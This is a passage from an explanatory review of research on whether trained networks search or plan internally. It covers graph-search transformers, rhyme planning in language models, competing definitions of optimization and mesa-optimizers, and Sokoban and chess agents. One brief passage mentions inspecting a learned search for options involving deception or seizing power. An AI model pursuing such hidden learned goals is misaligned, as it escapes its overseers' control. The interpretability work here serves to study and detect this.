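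It learned to do this even though its training examples showed only one correct path. Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation in *Emergence of Superposition*, based on a simplified two-layer model. Let μ be the strength with which a thought picks out edges that leave its current set. The model can't find the next vertices if μ is too small, and it concentrates on vertices that many edges lead to if μ is too large. For example, a vertex with two incoming edges from the set scores 2μ and a vertex with one scores μ, so after softmax the first has e^μ times the weight of the second. That factor is 2.7 when μ is 1 and 148 when μ is 5. They prove that, under mild conditions, training with continuous thoughts raises μ at first and then keeps it bounded, which leaves several options with comparable weights.

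The mechanism depends heavily on how the network learned. Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026), in *The Illusion of Superposition?*, removed the continuous thoughts from small networks trained from scratch, and the accuracy of a two-layer network fell from 94.5% to 13.8%. This shows that the network relies on its thoughts, but not that each thought must hold several options. In language models pretrained on ordinary text and then trained on the same kind of task, removing the thoughts lowered accuracy by at most one percentage point. Those models had found the answer from the question alone, and it dominated their thoughts from the first step.

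*Do Latent Tokens Think?* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result. When continuous thoughts were exchanged between unrelated multiple-choice questions, the accuracy of Meta's language model Llama 3 8B stayed at about 61%. Exchanging written reasoning lowered it from 62.8% to 43.4%. A model that uses Coconut is therefore not necessarily searching in its continuous thoughts.

Where the mechanism exists, it omits parts of breadth-first search. The network produces a fixed number of thoughts instead of stopping when it finds the goal. Each thought also mixes vertices together without recording which vertex led to which. This is enough to decide whether a destination is reachable, but recovering the route would take further work.

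### Rhymes chosen before the line

Rhyming poetry provides a simple test of whether ordinary language models plan ahead without writing the plan down. A model that writes one word at a time could choose a rhyme only when it reaches the end of a line, or it could choose the rhyme before it starts the line.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied planned rhymes in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. They broke its activations down into features, patterns that often correspond to a recognisable concept. In one example, the first line of a couplet ends with "grab it" and the model ends the second with "rabbit". Features for possible rhyme words can become active at the line break, before the model starts the second line. When the team inserted a different word's feature at that point, the model ended the line with that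 word in 70% of cases across 25 poems. However, they found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems examined.

*What's the plan?* (2026) separates two parts of such planning. In forward planning, the model represents a later word in advance. In backward planning, it uses that representation to choose the words in between, such as writing "an" because the planned answer starts with a vowel. The paper reports evidence of planning in 23 open models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters.

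The evidence is weaker for backward planning, which would be closer to the search procedures in earlier sections because the model would be finding steps that lead to a goal. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the features for one rhyme at the end of the first line and added features for another. In models with 8 billion to 14 billion parameters, this changed both the final word and the words before it, but the new middle words did little to make the new rhyme more likely. While the intervention was active, the model was just as likely to produce the new rhyme after the original middle words as after the altered ones. When the researchers kept the altered words but removed the intervention, the model still returned to the original rhyme nearly 60% of the time. If the model had carefully chosen the middle words to lead to the new rhyme, they would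 probably have favoured it more strongly.

Rhyme planning seems to depend on model size. In *Where's the Plan?* (2026), rhyme information that probes could read at the line break emerged as models grew larger. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) looked for the planning site in smaller open models of up to 2.6 billion parameters. Across 8,640 generated lines, interventions at the line break strongly affected the next word, but the effect faded before the end of the line and did not control the rhyme. The small models may choose their rhymes only when they reach them, or they may store a plan in a form that the method could not detect. The paper treats its result as a failure to find planning rather than as evidence that the models do not plan.

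Even in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an early choice of rhyme is not evidence of a search. The intervention shows that a word represented at the line break can determine the ending, but not how the model selected that word. Several candidate words may be active at once, but the experiments do not show the model trying out a line for each and keeping the best one.

Rhyme is also unusually convenient for studying planning. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026) suggests that models have distinct features for groups of rhyming words because poems and nursery rhymes are common in their training text. A search for similar features in computer code and cooking found none clear enough to locate a planning site. Models may plan in those areas too, but a method that depends on such features cannot detect it.

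## Definitions of search and of optimization

Whether a model that picks its rhyme in advance has searched for it depends partly on the definition of search. Researchers use several definitions, written for different purposes, and a procedure can meet one but not another.

### Searching a space for high scores

Hubinger and colleagues supplied the definition behind much of the debate about learned search. They call a system an optimizer if it is "internally searching through a search space" of possible outputs, policies, plans or the like for elements that score high on an objective function. The system must also contain an explicit representation of that function.

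Monte Carlo tree search on the example graph meets all the requirements, with the reward for reaching G as its explicit objective. Breadth-first search also has an explicit goal, but it selects by score only if a yes-or-no test counts as a score. In the paper's glossary, the last requirement is an "internally-represented" objective rather than an explicit one. A network could arguably meet that version with an objective spread over many weights.

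The definition separates what a system is optimized to do from what it optimizes for. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle because its designer searched for a tool that would, but the cap runs no search. Similarly, Hubinger and colleagues say that training optimizes image classifiers for accuracy, but the classifiers in general do not optimize anything themselves. TreeQN, an agent whose designers built a tree search over predicted states into the network, does count as an optimizer.

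In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Evan Hubinger explains why the definition concerns internal structure and not behaviour. Suppose a model learns to solve small mazes, each with a green arrow at the exit. It would behave the same in training whether it was heading for the exit or for the arrow, and the difference would show only in a maze where the arrow is somewhere else. Hubinger argues that to predict which kind of model training will produce, one has to know which internal structures training tends to favour.

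Looking inside a program can mislead researchers about its objective, because a component that looks like a score to maximize may be the opposite. The podcast's host, Daniel Filan, describes a route-finding program with a variable called my_utility, which holds the length of a path. The function that should maximize it finds the minimum by mistake. Given the example graph's routes S–B–E–G, with a "utility" of 3, and S–A–D–F–G, with 4, the program would return the first. Hubinger answers that the program's real objective is the negative of path length. Researchers therefore have to infer an objective from how the parts work together.

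People are another difficult case. Hubinger and colleagues use them as an example of optimizers that evolution produced, but *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?* objects that humans clearly fail the definition because most of their optimization is implicit. In the interview, Hubinger agrees that a massive search before every movement would be impractical, but he maintains that people do search when they consider long-term strategies. He calls humans a meaningful but non-central example.

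Hubinger's team acknowledges in *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* that nobody has a general and precise definition of an optimizer, which is part of why it is hard to tell whether a given model is one. *Clarifying mesa-optimization* also describes the question as very hard to answer for most networks, and gives sparse linear regression, a way of fitting data with only a few variables, as a debatable case.

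### Selection and control

Abram Demski responded to the 2019 definition by dividing optimization into two kinds. A selection process constructs a candidate, evaluates it and tries again, and only its final choice matters. Simulated annealing, which makes random changes to a candidate and mostly keeps the ones that help, is a typical example. A control process takes only one path. A heat-seeking missile reads its sensors and adjusts its course, and each adjustment changes what it can do next. It can't fly one route, note the result and go back to try another.

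Demski objected that people used one word for both selection and control, and that the 2019 definition covered only selection. That definition leaves out bottle caps, which seems reasonable, but it also leaves out far more capable systems, such as plants, that steer towards outcomes without any search. The distinction also affects how to measure optimization. A common proposal is to use the size of the target that a process hits within a space of possibilities, with a smaller target meaning more optimization. One can compare the final choice of a selection process with a random candidate from the same space, but for a control process such as a missile, one has to imagine routes it never flew and decide which would count as unoptimized.

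A system can have an explicit goal without performing a search. A thermostat, the standard example of control, compares a room's temperature with a set value and turns on the heater if the room is too cold. The set value is a fairly explicit goal, but the thermostat never constructs or scores alternatives.

Demski tried several ways to separate selection from control more sharply and found exceptions to each. Perfect feedback does not distinguish the two, because gradient descent selects a network's weights with noisy feedback, and a thermostat with a perfect thermometer is still a controller. Another test is whether earlier choices leave later options unchanged. A gambler at a row of slot machines with fixed odds has the same options every time, but every pull wins or loses money, so Demski regards this as a control problem. He came closest by separating processes in which only the end result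 counts from those in which every step counts. But natural selection acts on living organisms as it goes along, and he still considers it an obvious case of selection.

The two kinds also differ by degree. If checking a candidate requires no resources, a process can check them all and return the best. As checking requires more resources, the process has to choose more carefully what to check. If it can't check anything, it has to produce one good answer outright, which is control. *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (Vendrov, 2022) similarly treats a process as more search-like the more candidates it evaluates before returning the best one. Its central examples of search are A* and gradient descent, and its central counterexample is the thermostat. Even the thermostat is debatable, since one could describe it as searching a space with two options, on and off.

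Many systems combine selection and control. A chess program acts as a controller when it plays a move, because it cannot take the move back, but it chooses the move by selection, searching a tree in which it can go back and try alternatives. The rule that decides which position to examine next in that search also works like a controller, because every check uses up time. Demski came to suspect that selection and control are partly two ways of analysing a system rather than two types of system.

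### Systems that return to a target

Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* defines optimization by behaviour alone. An optimizing system is a physical process in which some part of the world "moves predictably towards a small set of target configurations". It must do this from any starting point in a broad set, called the basin, and despite disturbances along the way. Flint wanted one concept to cover both a computer solving an optimization problem and a team of people building a house. The builders can recover from a disturbance, for example by replacing a wall that someone removed overnight.

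The essay's computational example finds the square root of two by gradient descent on (x² − 2)². At each step, the program replaces its estimate x with

x − 0.001 · 4x(x² − 2).

From a first guess of 1, the program moves to 1.004 and gradually approaches 1.414. If someone changes the estimate to 3 while the program is running, the next step gives 2.916, and later steps bring it back down to the same answer. Most programs would crash or return something wrong after such a change. The essay slightly overstates the basin by including every possible estimate, because from −1 this program would reach the negative root.

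Flint's definition clearly includes some simple systems and excludes others. A ball in a valley qualifies, since it rolls to the bottom from anywhere on the slopes, even after a push. Billiard balls do not, because moving one changes where they all come to rest. A capped bottle of water does not qualify either, because the water stays where it is and any that gets out does not return. A growing tree qualifies, although it cannot be divided into a part that optimizes and a part that is optimized.

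Flint rejects the question of which part of a system is the optimizer. Eliezer Yudkowsky had earlier measured optimization by how unlikely a desirable outcome would be without it. Filan objected that this definition might make a person's liver an optimizer for money, since the person could not earn any without it. Flint replies that the person and the economy together form an optimizing system, and that singling out the liver makes no more sense than asking whether a planet or its star does the orbiting.

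The drawback of this approach is that very simple systems qualify. *Defining optimization*, from the research group Dovetail, accepts that anything that settles into a stable state counts, and reserves the more interesting cases for a separate concept of agents. It also notes that any such definition has to deal with the problem that one could describe whatever a system ends up doing as its target.

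A model can search internally without forming an optimizing system in Flint's sense. For example, a route planner with an outdated map can compare many routes and still send every driver to a closed bridge. Flint's definition is also hard to apply to a network's own computation. NicholasKees and janus point out that an image classifier takes in a huge variety of images and narrows them down, layer by layer, until nearly all the probability is on one label. Thousands of different photographs of cats end up at "cat", and a little noise in a photograph usually makes no difference. The computation therefore has a broad basin, a small target and some resistance to disturbance, but few people would call it the kind of optimization that a theory of learned goals is about. Flint does not count a network that identifies faces as an optimizing system either, but the reason depends on the whole physical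 system, so a definition applied only to the network's computation would need a further condition to exclude classifiers.

### Planning without an explicit world model

Bush and colleagues used a narrower concept, planning, for their Sokoban network. In reinforcement learning, planning usually means using an explicit model of the world to choose actions with good predicted consequences. Under that definition, a model-free network could never plan, whatever it computed internally. They therefore dropped the requirement for an explicit model. Under their definition, an agent plans if it forms plans, meaning sequences of possible future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts.

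Each condition requires different evidence. If the agent forms plans, its activations should contain information about future actions or their effects. If it evaluates those plans, it should avoid or improve bad ones. If the plans guide its behaviour, changing them should change what it does.

MuZero, which searches a learned model before each move, meets all the conditions. An agent that uses a world model only during training and then reacts directly to each situation does not meet them, however farsighted its moves are. Bush and colleagues deliberately exclude such "background planning". Similarly, the values in a finished table from value iteration reflect consequences many steps away, but looking up the next move does not involve forming a sequence of actions, so any planning happened earlier.

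This definition of planning is close to older ones. In classical AI, planning means searching for a sequence of actions that leads to a goal, and the neuroscientists Mattar and Lengyel describe it as choosing actions by how desirable their outcomes are. The definition is looser than the 2019 definition of an optimizer because it doesn't require an explicit objective or a comparison between plans, so an agent that repairs a single plan could qualify. It is stricter because it requires plans to affect what the agent does, which excludes a system that searches a space of plans and then ignores the result.

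The evaluation condition is the hardest to apply. Bush and colleagues allow an agent to predict consequences by any method, so an outside observer has to infer the prediction from its effects. A plan that improves is evidence of evaluation, but a procedure could also build plans in stages, with early versions that look like mistakes only because they are unfinished.

### The goal as an input

*What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* (2022), by the alignment researcher John Wentworth, argues that "babble and prune" is a poor description of how people plan and even of classical algorithms. Babble and prune, which the word "search" often brings to mind, means generating complete candidates and discarding the bad ones. When A* looks for a route from Los Angeles to Seattle, it builds on routes to intermediate places such as Sacramento or Portland instead of generating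 many complete routes and comparing them.

Wentworth defines general-purpose search by its inputs and outputs. It takes a problem or goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan that solves the problem or does well on the goal. Evaluating a plan's consequences matters for checking whether the search works, but the search need not evaluate them internally. It also need not solve every problem someone could state, which would be computationally infeasible.

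The main consequence is that such a search is retargetable, meaning that one can change its goal and leave the rest alone. To make value iteration find routes to F instead of G on the example graph, one starts with the 0 at F and applies the same update. D then gets a distance of 1, A gets 2 and S gets 3, so the first move from S is now to A. The finished table for G is not retargetable, because it contains only distances to G.

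Flint also uses the term, for systems that a tiny physical change can redirect to a new target. Changing a few numbers in its memory can redirect a robot that moves a vase, but a ball in a valley has no such numbers. A tree lies in between, since changing the shape of its leaves would require editing the DNA in all its cells.

Retargetability also lets a search procedure call itself to solve subproblems. Planning a route to Seattle includes the smaller problem of reaching Sacramento, which the same procedure can solve with a different destination. NicholasKees and janus add that even a system with only one final goal may need interchangeable targets if it breaks its task into smaller problems.

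A general search still needs shortcuts, and Wentworth argues that these can be general too. One method is to ignore some of a problem's constraints, solve the easier version, and use its solution as a guide. In a maze, for example, the straight-line distance to the exit ignores the walls but is a useful estimate of the distance remaining. This way of estimating distance depends on the type of environment, but it works for many destinations.

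The definition describes inputs and outputs, so researchers can infer little from it about what to expect inside a network. They can still use it to design an experiment: find the part that specifies the goal, change it, and see whether the rest of the computation adapts. However, a procedure designed for one fixed goal could search extensively and still fail this test.

### Search without candidate solutions

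Wentworth illustrates human planning with a trip to the grocery store. The shopper has a dozen stores to choose from but little free time, so she first looks for an opening in her calendar, preferably just before she goes home so that frozen food won't melt. She then picks the store nearest to where she will be at that time, without ever listing complete trips.

NicholasKees and janus take search-like procedures that match no textbook algorithm as a reason to define search more abstractly. In all their examples, a process starts with a large space of possibilities, often only implied by the problem, and narrows it to a single solution that meets some criterion. A process that finds one solution among 2ᴺ possibilities has done N bits of optimization, and one can ask which part of the process contributed those bits.

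Suppose the shopper has ten possible times and 12 stores, which makes 120 combinations, or about 6.9 bits. Choosing a time leaves 12 combinations and accounts for about 3.3 bits. Choosing the nearest store accounts for the other 3.6. The shopper therefore does nearly half of the narrowing before considering any particular store, and an observer who looked only for complete trips would miss that part.

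A search can also work on objects that do not correspond to solutions, such as constraints on the solution. A chess player may look for threats, because every acceptable plan has to deal with them. Someone planning a distant trip knows that it will probably involve booking a flight and getting to the airport, whatever the destination. Each constraint rules out a large part of the search space or splits the problem into smaller ones.

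Another way to reduce the work of a search is to compress the space it covers. Chess masters remember positions from real games better than novices do because they store familiar groups of pieces as single units. The advantage disappears when the pieces are placed randomly. Their representation of the board evidently leaves out most arrangements that never come up in play. A search that uses such a representation considers fewer possibilities, but its candidates may look nothing like moves or board positions.

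This account covers forms of search that the other definitions could miss, but it again fails to separate search from classification. A network that picks one of 1,000 labels reduces a large space to a single answer that meets a criterion, and does about ten bits of optimization. The number of bits measures how much a process has narrowed the possibilities, whether or not it did so by searching.

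### A definition that covers every search

In 2024, the researcher Rubi Hudson tried to find a definition that covered every kind of search and that researchers could still use to recognize one. Hudson wanted this because if researchers could locate a search inside a network, they might be able to identify the search's goal and perhaps replace it.

Hudson compared three methods with little in common. Babble and prune generates random options and uses the best ones to guide the next round. Stochastic gradient descent keeps a single option and adjusts it repeatedly. Binary search starts with all the options and repeatedly discards half of those left, as when looking up a name in a sorted list. A search can also look for actions to take now, outcomes to aim for, or points in between, such as a bottleneck in a maze, and can handle these one at a time or in groups.

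The resulting definition describes a process that generates initial sets of options from its input or background assumptions, repeatedly uses those sets to generate new ones, and ends by choosing a single action. The options may be actions, outcomes or intermediate points. Hudson thinks this definition covers everything one could reasonably call search, but calls it useless because it is far too broad to help anyone identify search in a network. Many of the procedures it covers would not have a consistent goal for researchers to find.

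The alternative is to look for the smaller operations that make up a search. Hudson gives a list, which is not meant to be complete:

| Substep | What happens to the options |
|---|---|
| Generating | new options appear |
| Eliminating | some options drop out |
| Evaluating | options receive scores |
| Comparing | options receive a ranking without explicit scores |
| Modifying | some options change their properties |
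| Merging | a smaller set replaces a larger one and keeps its properties |
| Splitting | a larger set replaces a smaller one, as the reverse of merging |
| Thinking | the options stay the same, but the process considers the input differently |
| Rearranging | the same options appear in a different order or grouping |
| Selecting | later steps use only some of the options, or the process makes its final choice |

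Hudson expects the individual operations in a search to be easier to define and detect than a whole search. Once researchers have found one operation, they can look for others connected to it and follow how they develop during training. Even a list of the options under consideration at each stage would be informative, especially if some of them involved deception or seizing power.

The categories overlap. Merging two options has the same result as modifying one and eliminating the other, so two researchers could describe the same computation differently and expect it to behave differently on new problems. Hudson also considers a single substep strong evidence of search, which seems too optimistic for some of them. For example, an image classifier evaluates its labels and selects one, and a thermostat modifies its output in response to a reading. A combination of substeps, such as generating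 options and eliminating those with low scores, would be better evidence than any single one.

### Too narrow or too wide

The disagreement between Vendrov and Wentworth shows why an intermediate definition is hard to find. Vendrov counts a process as search only to the extent that it evaluates candidates. People solving a difficult problem may directly evaluate only a few dozen possibilities and otherwise rely on abstractions and analogies, so he calls their reasoning "not very search-like". Wentworth considers the same reasoning a prime example of general-purpose search. Using Vendrov's narrower definition, a researcher could conclude that a highly capable planner hardly searches.

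Vendrov objects to the wider definition using the example of Gauss-Jordan elimination, the standard method for solving systems of linear equations. Given x + y = 5 and x − y = 1, it adds the equations to get 2x = 6, so x = 3 and y = 2. The method never tests candidate values, but it takes any problem from a very large class and returns a solution, so it seems to satisfy Wentworth's definition. Vendrov finds it strange to call this a search. In the discussion below Vendrov's essay, Wentworth acknowledges using "search" and a narrow sense of "optimization" almost interchangeably, and argues that this general problem-solving is what matters for the debate about mesa-optimizers.

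Another commenter objects that the wide definition would include lookup tables. Wentworth replies that the definition excludes methods that work only for a small number of problems. That rules out small tables, but the boundary depends on what counts as a small number. The example graph has 56 pairs of different start and goal vertices. A table could take the start and goal as inputs and record the right first move for each pair, or that no route exists, so it would give the same answers as a search. A larger graph would need a larger table, but the inputs and outputs alone would still not distinguish the table from a search.

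Requiring a comparison of scores still leaves the definition too broad, because any function that takes a maximum compares scores. The last step of an image classifier goes through the labels and returns the one with the highest score. On a loose reading, this meets Hubinger and colleagues' 2019 definition of an optimizer, although they explicitly say that classifiers are not, in general, optimizers. To exclude the classifier, one has to add that picking the largest number from a finished list is too trivial to count, or that the scores do not express an objective in the relevant sense.

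Vendrov suggests a way to make the first of these replies more precise. He would not call an algorithm very search-like if it takes five steps of gradient descent in a billion-dimensional space and then acts, because whatever set its starting point and error signal did almost all of the optimization. The classifier's final comparison also contributes little, since the earlier layers have already given the right label the highest score. On this view, how search-like a procedure is depends on how much of the optimization the comparison does, but Vendrov offers no way to measure that share in a trained network and no threshold above which a procedure would count as search.

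## Which learned procedures the definitions include, and where they go wrong

Nobody can yet measure how much comparing options contributes to what a network does, but the experiments can show whether a network holds several options at once, whether it scores them, and whether the scores determine the output. The table sorts the four best-documented procedures by these features and by two that matter for learned goals: whether the network contains an objective, and whether researchers can change the goal without changing the rest of the procedure.

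| Procedure | Holds alternatives | Scores them | Chooses one | Contains an objective | Goal can change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backward chaining in trees | Not in the climb, but in the fallback heuristic | Only in the heuristic, and mostly without regard to the goal | The climb has only one possible result | A goal vertex | Yes, through the prompt |
| Reachable-set merging | Yes, as sets of vertices rather than routes | At most yes or no | Yes, by a step that remains partly unexplained | A goal vertex | Yes, through the prompt |
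| Bidirectional plan construction in Sokoban | Yes, as competing routes | Yes, by strength of activation | Yes | Disputed | The target squares can; the aim of the game, not shown |
| Look-ahead in chess | Two lines, in selected puzzles | Unclear | Yes, but other preferences can prevail | An estimate of winning, which does not choose the move | Not shown |

### Alternatives, scores and choices

In the tree-solving transformer, the fallback heuristic looks more like a textbook search than the climb does. Brinkmann and colleagues trained probes to read the children of the current vertex from the last position. The probes scored 0 out of 100 after layer 4, 48 after layer 5 and 98 after layer 6. Probes for which of these children were leaves scored 50 after layer 5 and 96 after layer 6. By the end of the pass, the network therefore represents the possible next moves and whether each leads further,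 and it favours those that do. In effect, the heuristic generates options, scores them and chooses one, but the scores mostly ignore the goal. The network relies on this heuristic when it cannot work out the answer. The climb works out the answer without comparing options, so a definition of search that requires a comparison would include the heuristic and exclude the climb.

Whether the definitions include reachable-set merging depends on what counts as a candidate. If candidates are next moves, A and B in the example graph are alternatives, and the network stores a set for each. If they are complete routes, the network has no candidates, because a set doesn't record the order of its vertices. The only score the sets could supply is whether they contain the goal. A's and B's sets both eventually do, so this score would not rank one above the other.

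The Sokoban network has the strongest case for all of the first three columns, since competing routes gain or lose activation and the stronger one suppresses the other. However, activation is an imperfect score of a route's quality, because the weights for going straight are larger than those for turning, so straight routes gain strength whether or not they are good.

The chess network counts as searching only if it scores the positions that moves lead to. Scoring every legal move, as its output stage does, is not enough, because a classifier also scores every label. The layer-12 head kept two competing lines separate, but in puzzles with several possible checkmates, Cruz saw its attention extend across lines and took this as a hint of a more sophisticated evaluation. Sandmann and colleagues report that the spread of probability over the moves stays roughly constant from layer to layer while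 the ranking changes. The network therefore does not seem to eliminate moves gradually, although it could compare lines in some other way.

### What counts as an explicitly represented objective

Breadth-first search is a useful comparison because its goal is easy to locate. The code tests whether the current vertex is the goal, and the input specifies the goal vertex, G. Both are needed to define the objective function, which gives 1 to any route that ends at G and 0 to all others.

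The tree-solving transformer's input includes a goal token, but the reconstructed circuit contains no goal test. The circuit starts its climb at the goal, G, so every chain it builds leads to G and no check is needed. The network does seem to detect when a chain has reached the current position. If the root is only four steps from the goal, the head in the sixth layer stops acting as a deduction head. This works as a stopping condition, but it does not score anything.

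On a strict reading, then, the goal token is only one input to the objective, and the rest of the objective exists only as a regularity in the weights. The looser term in the 2019 paper's glossary, "internally-represented", might allow this. But a lookup table that takes the goal as an input would also contain a goal token, so the token alone seems insufficient. The graph-search transformer may come closer to meeting the definition. If its final step checks which neighbour's set contains G, it has a real test for the goal, but the reconstruction does not establish how that step works.

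A target channel in the Sokoban network is much like a goal token spread over a map. Most of the eight entity channels mark the target squares. The network starts routes at a target, but it also adds negative activation there to stop routes from running past. A mark on a target square therefore indicates to the rest of the network where a route should end, not simply that the square is good. One could test this by writing a false target into these channels and checking whether the network pushes a box there. A positive result would show that the channels specify the goal, but not that the network scores outcomes by how many boxes have reached a target.

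The path activations are a more serious candidate for a learned objective. Taufeeque and colleagues compare them to a Q function, which estimates the total future reward from taking a given action in a given situation, although the activations ignore route length and the mechanism that picks a winner favours some directions. Each activation also serves as both plan and score. High activation in a box-right channel means both that the box is going to move right and that moving right currently looks best. An objective function in the usual sense can score candidates the system has not adopted, but the path activations can score a route only by making it part of the plan. They are still the best case for a learned objective in the table, but they seem to favour something closer to "a connected route" than to "high reward".

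The chess network has the opposite problem. Its value output is an explicit evaluation, trained to predict the result of the game, but a separate output chooses the move. That output was trained to match how often a tree search visited each move. The two outputs share all 15 layers and then diverge, so the network can rate one move higher and play another. A system could therefore hold alternatives, contain an objective and choose an option without the objective determining the choice. To count as an optimizer, it must also have the right connections between these parts.

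The last column needs similar care, because a lookup table could also accept any vertex as the goal, as both path-finding transformers do. A more informative test would change the goal inside the network, for example by replacing the copy of G at the last position after the first layer and checking whether the later layers climb from the new vertex. Causal scrubbing does not quite test this, because its swaps should leave the answer unchanged, while a test of retargeting needs a swap that should change it. In Sokoban, the interventions sent boxes along different routes to the same targets. In chess, steering the network away from safe play changed how it evaluated moves, but there is no reason to think it stopped playing to win.

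### How the definitions sort the procedures

None of the four clearly qualifies as an optimizer on a strict reading of the 2019 definition. The Sokoban network probably does if an internal stand-in for the objective is enough. Under Demski's distinction between selection and control, the backward climb is partly control, because it follows a single path, and partly selection, because only the final answer counts. The Sokoban network selects a route, then acts as a controller when it makes moves it cannot undo.

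Bush and colleagues wrote their definition of planning for the Sokoban network, and it includes that network. The tree-solving transformer forms a path and acts on it, but it is unclear what evaluating that path would involve when no other path exists. Wentworth's definition, the broadest, requires plans for a wide range of goals. It includes both path-finding transformers more easily than the other definitions do, up to the sizes they can handle, even though these procedures compare the fewest alternatives.

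### A test for a frontier misses merged sets

A researcher who suspects that the graph-search transformer runs breadth-first search would expect the search to have just reached v3 after the third round on a path of eight edges. But if the network merges the largest sets available, the starting vertex's set already extends to v8, the end of the path, by then. A probe for a frontier at v3 would find nothing that singles out that vertex, and the researcher might conclude that the network relies on shortcuts, even though it has already found the whole path.

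The test also covers too few tokens. Breadth-first search grows one region from the start, while this network grows a set at every vertex. Probing only the start's token would miss the sets elsewhere that make the large jumps possible. Saparov and colleagues' method avoids both mistakes by identifying what information each token has received, without assuming that a particular set will appear at a particular layer.

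Tests of the chess network carry a similar risk. A textbook search has to consider the opponent's reply, but changing the activations at the square of that reply had little effect. This may not mean that the network ignores replies, since Cruz could read the opponent's moves from the activations with a probe. The network may use this information indirectly, for example through several squares at once, and changing one square at a time would miss that.

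### A readable future move need not come from a search

The 92% accuracy of the chess probe is easy to mistake for evidence of search. The probe that Jenner and colleagues trained estimates the destination of the third move as

Pr(t₃ = y | t₁) = softmax_y(h_yᵀ Uᵀ V h_t₁ + c),

where t₁ and t₃ are the destinations of the first and third moves, h_y is the network's activation vector at square y, and training the probe sets U, V and c. The probe receives the destination of the first move and looks for the square whose activations best match it. It reports one continuation of one move, and it could give the same answer whether the network had considered a single line or fifty. Cruz's later evidence for a second line came from interventions, not from a more accurate probe.

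A network may also contain information about its future output that it never uses. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* gives the example of a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict many of its later tokens, but the task requires no planning. *Where's the Plan?* found a less artificial case in rhyming couplets. In the largest Qwen3 and Llama-3 models it tested, with 32 and 70 billion parameters, probes could read the coming rhyme at the line break. Replacing the activations there with ones from a couplet with a different rhyme had almost no effect on the rhyme the model wrote, but the same replacement at the last word of the first line did change it. The line break may collect information from that word that the model doesn't use later.

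Google's Gemma-3-27B was the exception. Replacing its activations at the line break in layer 33 produced the other rhyme in 63% of samples. Five attention heads carried most of the information about the rhyme from the rhyme word to the line break, but changing only the top one, two or three of them had almost no effect. This is good evidence that the model uses what it stores at the line break, but it doesn't show that the model compared several rhymes.

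### One computation with three names

In the example graph, B starts with the set {B, E} and E starts with {E, G}. After a single merge, B has {B, E, G}.

One could call this step message passing, in which neighbouring points exchange summaries and update their own, because E sends its set to B. It is also dynamic programming, which solves large problems by combining stored answers to smaller ones, because B's two-step reach comes from two one-step reaches. Or one could call it a search that starts at B, looks two steps ahead and finds G. All three descriptions are accurate and give the same numbers throughout the computation, so no measurement of this step could show that only one is right.

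Calling the procedure "search" suggests that the goal guides the computation, while calling it "dynamic programming" suggests that the stored sets would work for any goal. One test is to change the goal in the prompt and check whether the sets in the early layers change. If they stay the same, the search for G is little more than a lookup at the end. If they change, the goal affects which parts of the graph the network explores.

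The same ambiguity affects the Sokoban network. Its kernels pass activation between neighbouring squares, spread something like value along a route, and extend plans from both ends. A researcher could present the same weights as evidence for or against learned search by choosing among these descriptions. The 2019 definition of an optimizer depends on the word "searching", so that choice can decide whether the network counts as one.

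### Regression as mesa-optimization

A defensible label can also lead readers to the wrong conclusion. In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to continue sequences of vectors. In the simplest task, each vector was the previous one multiplied by a hidden matrix, plus noise. Every sequence had a new matrix, so the network had to infer the rule from the sequence so far rather than memorise it.

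The team proposed that the network fits a temporary model Φ to the sequence by reducing its squared error,

L(Φ) = ½ Σ ‖s_{k+1} − Φ s_k‖²,

where s_k is the kth vector and the sum covers all the pairs seen so far. Gradient descent improves Φ in small steps. With ordinary numbers in place of vectors, suppose the sequence is 1, 2, 4. The pairs are 1→2 and 2→4, and the correct multiplier is 2. Starting from Φ = 0 with a step size of 0.1, the estimate and its prediction develop as follows:

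| Steps taken | Φ | Squared error L | Prediction after 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.625 | 6 |

Attention suits this calculation well. If Φ starts at zero and η is the step size, the prediction after one step is

η Σ s_{k+1} (s_k · s_t),

where s_t is the current vector. The current vector serves as the query, each earlier vector as a key, and the vector that followed it as the value. The formula needs a simplified kind of attention without the softmax. When the team trained single-layer networks of this kind, they matched one step of gradient descent almost exactly. Deeper ones learned a hybrid method that also transforms the inputs so that each step makes more progress. Standard seven-layer transformers predicted about as accurately as seven steps of that method.

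Von Oswald and colleagues called this mechanism a mesa-optimizer to stress that it came from training and was not built into the architecture. The label partly fits the 2019 definition, since there is a space of possible models, an objective, and a process that finds better models. But the objective is not fully explicit. The network never computes the value of the error, and it computes the prediction that Φ would make without writing out Φ itself. The team describes the result as a concrete toy model of mesa-optimization and says more work is needed outside their controlled setting.

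The objective here is to fit a temporary formula to numbers already in the input, and the formula disappears when the sequence ends. The network does not choose actions to bring about some state of the world, so it is misleading to treat this as an example of an AI system with its own goals. Taufeeque and colleagues similarly say that regression of this kind does not amount to agentic behaviour, meaning the pursuit of goals through action. They present their Sokoban network as a mesa-optimizer that does act.

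*On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (2024) proves that, under a condition on the first item in each sequence, training leads a one-layer linear transformer to perform one step of gradient descent on a least-squares problem, and concludes that the trained transformer is a mesa-optimizer. It also proves that this optimizer recovers the true distribution of the data only under a stronger condition, so a network can be called a mesa-optimizer without being very good at its task.

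The regression example still has some relevance to worries about learned goals. Von Oswald and colleagues gave their trained networks a new task in which the sequence alternated between inputs and answers: x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂ and so on. The networks still treated each item as something to predict from the one before it, so they also fitted a rule from y₁ to x₂, although the two were unrelated. With n examples, this adds n − 1 false pairs, and the predictions got worse before they improved. Inserting a specially trained separator token between examples helped considerably. The networks had learned an objective that suited their training data and kept applying it to a task it didn't suit, but this led to worse predictions, not to the pursuit of a goal.

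### Starting from an algorithm or from the network

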